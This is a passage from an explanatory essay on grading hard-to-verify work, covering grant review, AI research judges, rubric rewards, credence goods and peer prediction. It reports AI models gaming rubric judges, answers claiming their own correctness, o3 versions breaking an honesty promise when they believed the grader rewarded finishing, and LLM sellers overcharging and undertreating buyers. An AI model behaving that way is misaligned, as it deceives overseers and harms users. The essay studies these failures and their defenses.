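If the council does pay separately for a study of moving the houses, somebody has to judge whether the study is any good when it arrives. Research funders have asked panels of scientists to make similar judgements for decades, and have kept the scores. We can compare those scores with the papers and patents that followed to see whether the panels gave their best scores to the work that later proved valuable.

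That check answers only half of the council's question, because a judge who can pick the best memo from a pile may lose that ability once the writers learn what the judge likes.

### What review panels can predict

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each grant application a percentile score that ranks it against others its panel has reviewed, with lower scores being better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same panel and year, and allowed for differences in the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% and 14% fewer patents.

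Allowing for the applicants' publication records only reduced the citation gap from about 20% to 15%, so the reviewers must have seen something in the proposals that those records didn't show. Without this adjustment, a panel that just rewarded famous names would also look skilled, because famous scientists get cited more.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, someone guessing from the scores which was which would be right 54% of the time. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score never earned a citation.

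The two findings are mostly consistent. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, which is far larger. Dividing 44 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.08, and squaring that shows that scores explain less than 1% of the variation in citations, much as Fang and colleagues found. An agency that funds thousands of projects still gains a good deal from a 15% edge, though a panel choosing between two strong proposals does little better than chance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* interprets the two studies as showing that scores identify the top 2% and the weak applications but hardly separate those in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls.

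Both studies also leave out the proposals that the NIH rejected, which produced no NIH-funded papers to count. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with a test for selecting trainee pilots. Among all applicants, test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing flight school. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because those applicants were too alike for the test to separate them. Of the 39,337 NIH applications in the study, the agency funded 17%, and nearly all of those had scores in the best 30%. Officials hand-picked the funded applications with poorer scores and got applicants to fix the faults that reviewers had found, so these projects were often better than their scores suggested.

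The same problem affects studies of whether reviewers agree with each other. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites earlier agreement scores between 0 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Several of those scores came from the top applications only, and the paper cites a score of about 0.6 when researchers used the full range.

The best way around the problem is to follow rejected work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for the papers it rejects, and other researchers can still cite those papers. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, looked at 10,625 of them and asked which ones the conference should have taken if it had accepted 10% more. The runners-up with the highest average scores later drew more citations than papers chosen by lottery would have, so reviewers' scores were still informative well below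 the acceptance cutoff.

Wang also tested golden tickets, a popular remedy for cautious panels that lets each reviewer rescue one proposal the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The theory is that averaging scores buries bold work whose value only one reviewer sees. Among the ICLR papers, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as the lottery. The runners-up by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher on citations. Wang could trace later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal.

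### Work that nobody notices for years

All these studies use citations as the long-term outcome, but citations are also a proxy for quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists mostly cite papers that help them persuade readers, and that some studies with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. A panel could therefore predict citations perfectly just by sharing the field's prejudices.

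Citations can also arrive late, and the delay seems to be worst for unusual work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) studied research papers published in 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper's reference list combined journals that nobody had cited together before. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in their first few years, but more likely to be in the long run, so a reviewer who turned one down would have looked right for some time. This also makes the golden ticket's poor result less conclusive, since Wang's comparison with the lottery relied on short citation records. Li and Agha's study is a fairer test because it allowed between 5 and 33 years for grants to produce results.

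A few papers go largely unnoticed for decades before they are widely cited. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. Qing Ke and three coauthors (2015) searched 22 million papers for them and found a range of delays, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One of the most extreme was a 1958 paper with a recipe for making graphite oxide. Few people cited it until the 2000s, when physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted a cheap way to make something like it. Even a good reviewer in 1958 could not have given the recipe the score it later deserved, because its value depended on a discovery that nobody had made yet.

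### AI judges of research

Several groups have now trained AI models to do what the panels do. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gave a language model the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers from the same field and period, and rewarded it for choosing the more cited one. Their most accurate model was right on 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of the commercial model GPT-5.4. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything it had trained on.

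Although the model had trained only on citations, it also picked out the conference submissions with better review scores 88.5% of the time. Reviewers and citing authors evidently like similar things, but we can't tell from these figures whether both recognize quality or both follow fashion. The 2025 papers had also had little time to gather citations, so the test measures early popularity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only later.

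*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) set a harder task. Its model read a research goal and a proposed idea, with the results removed, and placed the idea in one of five bands by citations per year. It chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one band 90.6% of the time. But the training and test papers came from the same years, 2010 to 2024, so the model could learn which topics had become popular, which somebody judging an idea in 2012 would not have known.

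Benchmarks for such judges share the problems of citations. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 300 papers. They calculated each paper's "true" value from seven measures, including citations (29.5%), the journal's prestige (15.3%), and the size and international spread of the team (10.1%). A model could agree closely with that score by preferring papers from big international teams in prestigious journals. *SciImpact* (2026) also counts awards, patents, media attention and the use of published code and data, which at least makes it less likely that one community's habits determine the score.

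### Training on written criteria

Citations come too slowly for most training, so developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used them to train a model to write research plans. Another model extracted from each of a set of published papers a research goal and ten criteria that a good plan for it should meet. The model being trained was given only the goal, and a frozen copy of it graded its plans against the criteria.

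The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. Here is how often they preferred them on particular points:

| | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
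| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that a checklist can improve the parts of a plan that experts can see. Nobody carried out the plans, so the second row is a forecast. The bottom rows resemble the story of the adviser who neglects whatever the council doesn't mark, because the plans became more thorough and more complicated, and the grader was poor at noticing unnecessary cost.

Goel and colleagues also had three leading AI models compare the plans under the same instructions as the experts. The models' majority verdict matched the experts' about two-thirds of the time, a kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A panel like this can show which of two systems is better on average, but its verdict on any one plan is unreliable.

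### When the work aims at the judge

Developers knew before rubrics became common that a judge's scores can become less reliable as a model is trained on them. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against a learned model of people's preferences and scored the results with a better preference model. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that beyond a certain point, more training lowered the better model's scores.

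The reason is easy to see if one splits a judge's score into parts, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge might be biased toward long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be good. Honest memos differ mostly in quality, but a system in training can raise its score either by improving its work or by exploiting the judge's bias, and it will do whichever is easier. Averaging over thousands of attempts removes random errors in the judge's scores but not the bias.

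Giving judges written criteria doesn't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the criteria. They checked the answers with three leading models that took no part in training. With the weak judge, training scores kept rising, but scores from the three models rose much less. All three rejected 39% of the points the weak judge newly awarded early in medical training, and 65% by the end. Often, the weak judge had given the point to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

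The strong judge made far fewer such mistakes, but the answers still got worse in ways that the criteria didn't mention. The three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the *untrained* model's on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without the criteria. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the marks rewarded an answer for including something. It is much easier to list the facts that an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

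No patient or doctor took part, so it is reasonable to ask which verdict to believe. The loss of factual correctness is the most worrying result, because longer answers contained more false claims. By contrast, Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained model. Goel and colleagues penalized any plan over 750 words and stopped training early, which probably explains part of the difference.

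*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a system that learned to claim in its answers that they were correct, and judges who gave such answers high marks. At one stage of training, all eight answers to the same question earned full marks in 41% of cases, so the system could not learn from those marks which answer was best.

### Siding with the grader

A system might end up matching a judge's biases without knowing that the judge exists. It would be a bigger problem if the system worked out what the judge wanted and aimed for that. Ngo, in his exchange with Christiano, thought a system in training would know little about how people grade it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

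Christiano had pointed out that a model that follows its instructions is hard to tell apart from one that seeks high ratings. To separate them, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted, by training each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Stating the preferences in the instructions would have been less reliable, because models often guess that such a statement is a test.

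The model then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed its behavior by 16 percentage points early on and by 78 points later, when its written reasoning often showed that it had noticed the conflict. On average across 14 sets of tests on harmless matters of coding style, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices between the other parties changed little. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

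As a check on the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party. But they measured only programming tasks, the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and OpenAI's customers never used these versions, so the study doesn't show that a released model would behave this way. It still counts against Ngo's expectation, since more training made the model more responsive to its estimate of what the grader wanted.

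The 9% is as troubling for the council as the 87%. An AI adviser like the later model would write an honest memo for an official it believed valued honesty, and the official would conclude that the adviser was honest. The same adviser would write a different memo for an official it believed wanted a barrier.

### What the defenses achieve

The simplest defense is to compare the scores with those of a second judge that isn't used in training. When Goel and colleagues did this, their grader's scores kept rising after about 120 steps, while a stronger model's scores for the same plans stopped improving. They used the version from step 100. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains the logic of such comparisons. A constant bias in one judge cannot make its scores rise while the other's fall, so when the two diverge, the system has started exploiting the judge it trains with. *Rubric Dropout* also hides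 a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the list keeps changing during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how much the trained model's writing differed depending on whether it could see the criteria. That difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point at which the three leading models' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to tell when to stop training. The weak judge's scores never showed when to stop.

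In the same experiments, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one also cut the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. *OPD Before RL* regraded answers with a judge that had to quote the passage earning each mark, which lowered the scores of answers that had merely claimed to be right.

Refreshing the criteria during training has a weaker record. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to run errands across simulated apps. Their judge wrote new criteria after seeing each batch of attempts and dropped any criterion that every attempt had met. It was not told whether an errand had succeeded, but the researchers could check afterward with automatic tests. On 168 new errands, the agent succeeded 81.1% of the time after training on fixed criteria and 82.1% with refreshed ones. On 417 harder errands,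 refreshing lowered the rate from 60.5% to 59.3%. The rate on the first set rose further, to 85.3%, when the judge also named the steps that had earned or lost each mark.

The agent trained on the true result succeeded only 80.0% of the time on the first set, so training with a judge that never saw the result worked at least as well. Ord calculated that a pass or fail carries little information, and a list of criteria carries more. But sensible steps toward sending a payment are easy to recognise. Judges do worse when early signs mislead, as did the language models that picked whichever Freeciv position was ahead.

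The remaining option is spot checks by experts, which took Goel and colleagues 45 minutes per comparison. The experts noticed that the plans had become harder to carry out, while the training judge had been giving them higher and higher marks for efficiency. The council's random audits could do the same job if an outside engineer and a housing specialist did them. They would catch padding, false claims and arguments aimed at the usual judge, but not mistakes that the auditors shared with that judge. In the 1980s, for example, most cardiologists wrongly believed that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives.

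## How to grade work whose result is never seen

The cardiologists found out they were wrong because somebody ran a trial, but much other work is never tested in one. Nobody will learn how a shelved pension plan would have turned out, and a patient whose back pain fades after an operation can't know whether it would have faded without it.

### Services the buyer can't judge

Economists have studied the patient's problem since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after paying for it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the gearbox. The mechanic may have replaced a sound part (overtreatment), done too little to fix the fault (undertreatment), or charged for work that wasn't done (overcharging).

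Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested remedies in an experiment with 936 people, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. Only the seller knew which, and the seller chose between an expensive treatment that cured both kinds and a cheap one that cured only small problems. Different groups played under different rules:

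| Rule | Buyers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Sellers must charge for the treatment they gave | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Buyers can recognize sellers they have met | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Buyers can choose among sellers | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Sellers must cure the problem | 82% | 0% | 84% |

Only the last rule, liability, made trade work well. Reputation brought in more buyers, but sellers undertreated them about as often as they did without it. Competition lowered prices, and the cheaper sellers gave worse treatment. Even with no rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although it cost them money.

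The experimenters could enforce liability because they knew what each buyer needed. No court could enforce a guarantee on a shelved pension reform, since nobody knows whether it would have worked. Buyers in the experiment also saw at the end of each round whether the treatment had cured them, so sellers could earn reputations based on results. An adviser's client may never learn whether the advice worked, so the experiment probably overstates how well reputation works when results are unseen.

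AI sellers have behaved worse than human sellers in the same game. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to maximize the seller's earnings. With no rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. About two-thirds of human buyers were willing to approach human sellers, and about half were willing to approach the AI.

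In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Sellers given no instruction about whose interests to serve almost always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Buyers kept coming back once prices were low enough. Letting buyers recognize sellers raised total earnings when the sellers had no stated goal and lowered them when the sellers were told to be selfish. A one-sentence instruction to maximize the combined earnings of both sides had a much larger effect, and sellers who received it rarely cheated.

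Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, they favored sellers whose AI had a generous one, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. When buyers couldn't see it, the gain disappeared. A client who can't check an AI adviser's results might check its goal instead. But the goal in these experiments was a sentence that the AI followed, whereas OpenAI's o3 learned during training to side with its grader, a goal nobody had written down for clients to read.

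### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Graders can also compare an answer with other people's answers. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, which discourages them from saying anything that others don't know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph but does better to write only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

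Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way around this. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln (share who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everybody's predictions. People also earn something for predicting accurately. Suppose a ministry asks several hundred economists whether a pension plan it shelved would have reduced poverty. They predict that 25% will say yes, and 40% do.

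- yes: ln (0.40 ÷ 0.25) = ln 1.6 = 0.47
- no: ln (0.60 ÷ 0.75) = ln 0.8 = −0.22

Yes wins even though most economists said no, because it was more common than they expected.

Suppose the economists all start out thinking that either 40% or 10% of them believe in the plan, and that the two cases are equally likely. Believers are four times as common in the 40% case, so an economist who believes in the plan now gives that case an 80% chance and expects 34% to say yes. A doubter gives it a 40% chance and expects 22% to say yes. The believer therefore thinks the doubters' predictions are too low, and expects yes to be more common than the group predicts. If the others are honest, the believer expects to score 0.17 by saying yes and −0.12 by saying no, while a doubter expects 0.02 for no and −0.33 for yes. Both expect a higher score from answering honestly, even though the believer expects to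 be in the minority.

The result requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs and revise them in the same way. Each must also expect the others to be honest, because a group that agrees on a way of lying can sometimes earn just as much. Lehmann notes that people in real surveys often start with very different beliefs.

Few people can follow the formula, so most experimenters have simply told participants that honest answers earn the most. This works surprisingly well. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. Those told that honesty would earn them more said 47%, and those who really had to donate gave 44%. This is evidence that the promise works, not that the formula does. The promise also only corrected exaggeration, and an economist who answers honestly can still be wrong about pensions.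 After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann couldn't yet recommend any of them for science, policy or business.

### Peer prediction, for people and for AI

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. In one common version, if your report leads a judge to raise the probability of another person's report from 20% to 40%, you earn ln (0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.69. In an experiment where people played a simple version over many rounds, they soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People paid a flat fee were more honest.

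Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models. They trained a model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then trained it to prefer answers that had scored well on peer prediction. It recovered most of the lost accuracy. The judge that supplied the probabilities was about one-sixtieth the size of the models it scored. Asking a judge directly which answer was better worked less well, even with a judge fifty times larger than the first. Qiu and colleagues think weak judges work well for peer prediction because they can't work out the answer themselves, so a helpful or misleading report changes their predictions more.

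This is promising for judging systems that know more than their overseers. But the questions came from tests with known answers, and the method worked best on topics where reasoning leads different people to the same answer. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A pension memo probably has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics. Deceptive answers could also score higher than honest ones when enough models lied. In one test with four models, this happened once two were lying, although honest answers still scored higher with a smaller judge.

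### Forecasting what careful people will say

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the forecasts of a separate group with a good track record. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, they will all converge on the most accurate answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they agree. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing any, and win the same prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the research, saying zero will no longer win the prize, so Karger and colleagues would recruit people who care about their reputation for accuracy.

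They also considered a forecaster who finds a relevant article in a language few people read. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article. But the score depends on the other team's median forecast, and whoever finds the article must convince about half the team to move the median. They are likely to succeed with a plain fact, but much less likely to with an unpopular argument.

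Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups to forecast ten short-term questions, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third could win prizes drawn by lot. The median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where lower is better and the lottery group averaged zero. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the outcomes.

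So trying to match a skilled panel can make people nearly as careful as trying to match reality. But the panel was competing for prizes based on real outcomes, and two groups that only predict each other have no such check. Karger and colleagues tried this with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates were fairly close, but no one can observe the deaths under the policies that weren't adopted, and both teams had been reading about the same pandemic.

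Self-resolving markets, designed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the second group with a latecomer. People forecast one after another, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, as judged by the final one. If q is your forecast, p the previous one and r the final one, you earn

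r ln (q ÷ p) + (1 − r) ln ((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Moving the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 60%, and loses 0.08 if it ends back at 30%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters can't profit by all saying the same thing. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people share a starting belief and each holds a separate piece of evidence. The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most evidence, but that advantage mostly disappears if everyone has read the same three articles.

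### Shared mistakes

Like scoring forecasters against the crowd, all these methods can fail when the crowd is wrong. Suppose that in 1985 someone had asked cardiologists whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. If 90% had said yes and everyone had predicted that 90% would, the truth serum would have given both answers a score of zero, and reciprocal scoring would have penalized anyone who doubted the treatment. No method that relied only on the doctors' opinions could have shown how the drugs affected patients.

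The objection is weaker when some people know more than others. Suppose we ask whether Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 40% say yes, though people predicted only 25% would. Most people wrongly think the capital is Philadelphia. Those who know better expect this mistake, so they also predict few yes answers, and the correct answer turns out to be more common than predicted. The truth serum can therefore identify the correct answer when only a minority knows it, but not when nobody does.

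People can agree about the far future for trivial reasons, such as how a question is worded. In the public survey run with the 2022 existential-risk tournament, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A group asked only in percentages could therefore agree closely mostly because of the format. AI judges trained on similar text may also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The leading models that misjudged positions in the game Freeciv mostly made the same mistake, so each would have earned a good score for predicting the others.

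The tournament also measured how well participants predicted one another's views. The most accurate gave lower chances of catastrophe, and Karger and colleagues found that people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual view will probably score badly on such a test, whether or not the view is right. The results may therefore be a poor reason to trust the less worried.

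### Evidence that isn't opinion

A grader can often get some evidence from outside the group. Lehmann points out that forecasters still do best by being honest when there is only a chance of being scored, so random audits work for results that are expensive to check as well as for memos. A journal could ask reviewers which of ten studies would hold up, then repeat one at random. A ministry with ten rejected proposals could run a small pilot of one, chosen at random, and score its advisers on how well they predicted the result.

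A lottery can also choose between options that reviewers rate equally. Little is lost, since nobody could tell which option was better, and people sometimes get to see the result of an option they would have rejected. With two plans and forty towns, a government could randomly assign each plan to twenty towns and compare the average results. A lottery also makes forecasts easier to interpret. Governments impose mask mandates when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths where there is a mandate. If a coin flip decides, the mandate is not evidence of how bad the epidemic is. A country that has to choose one pension system for everybody will still see only that system's result, even if it chooses by lottery.

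Logic can expose some errors without any outcome at all. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a pension crisis by 2050 and a 6% chance by 2060. That is impossible, since a crisis by 2050 is also a crisis by 2060. Saying 8% for both gives a better total Brier score in every possible case:

| | 10% and 6% | 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis by 2060 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 |
| Crisis between 2050 and 2060 | 0.8936 | 0.8528 |
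| Crisis by 2050 | 1.6936 | 1.6928 |

This catches careless work, but somebody who gives every disaster a chance of zero is perfectly consistent.

A more informative check is to ask what the reasoning implies for the next few years. Suppose one group's theory of a distant disaster gives a 60% chance of a certain warning sign by 2030, and a rival theory gives 10%. If we started out thinking the theories equally likely, we should be 86% confident in the first if the sign appears and 31% confident if it doesn't. This only works for events on which the two sides' predictions differ. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those indicators will do little to settle their argument.

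Graders can test some preventive work by staging a smaller version of the danger. A company that has never been hacked can hire people to try to break into its systems, but a government can't stage a small nuclear attack to find out whether its threats deter one.

Even the promise of a later reward doesn't work for the largest dangers. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who is asked how likely a firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and is due a fee afterward. The adviser collects only if the firm survives, and so may as well say the risk is zero. Likewise, nobody will collect a prize for having predicted human extinction. A sponsor who wants careful estimates has to pay for them now, based on how they compare with somebody else's, so the choice of whose estimates to use for comparison matters a great deal. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%,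 and the median superforecaster at 1%.
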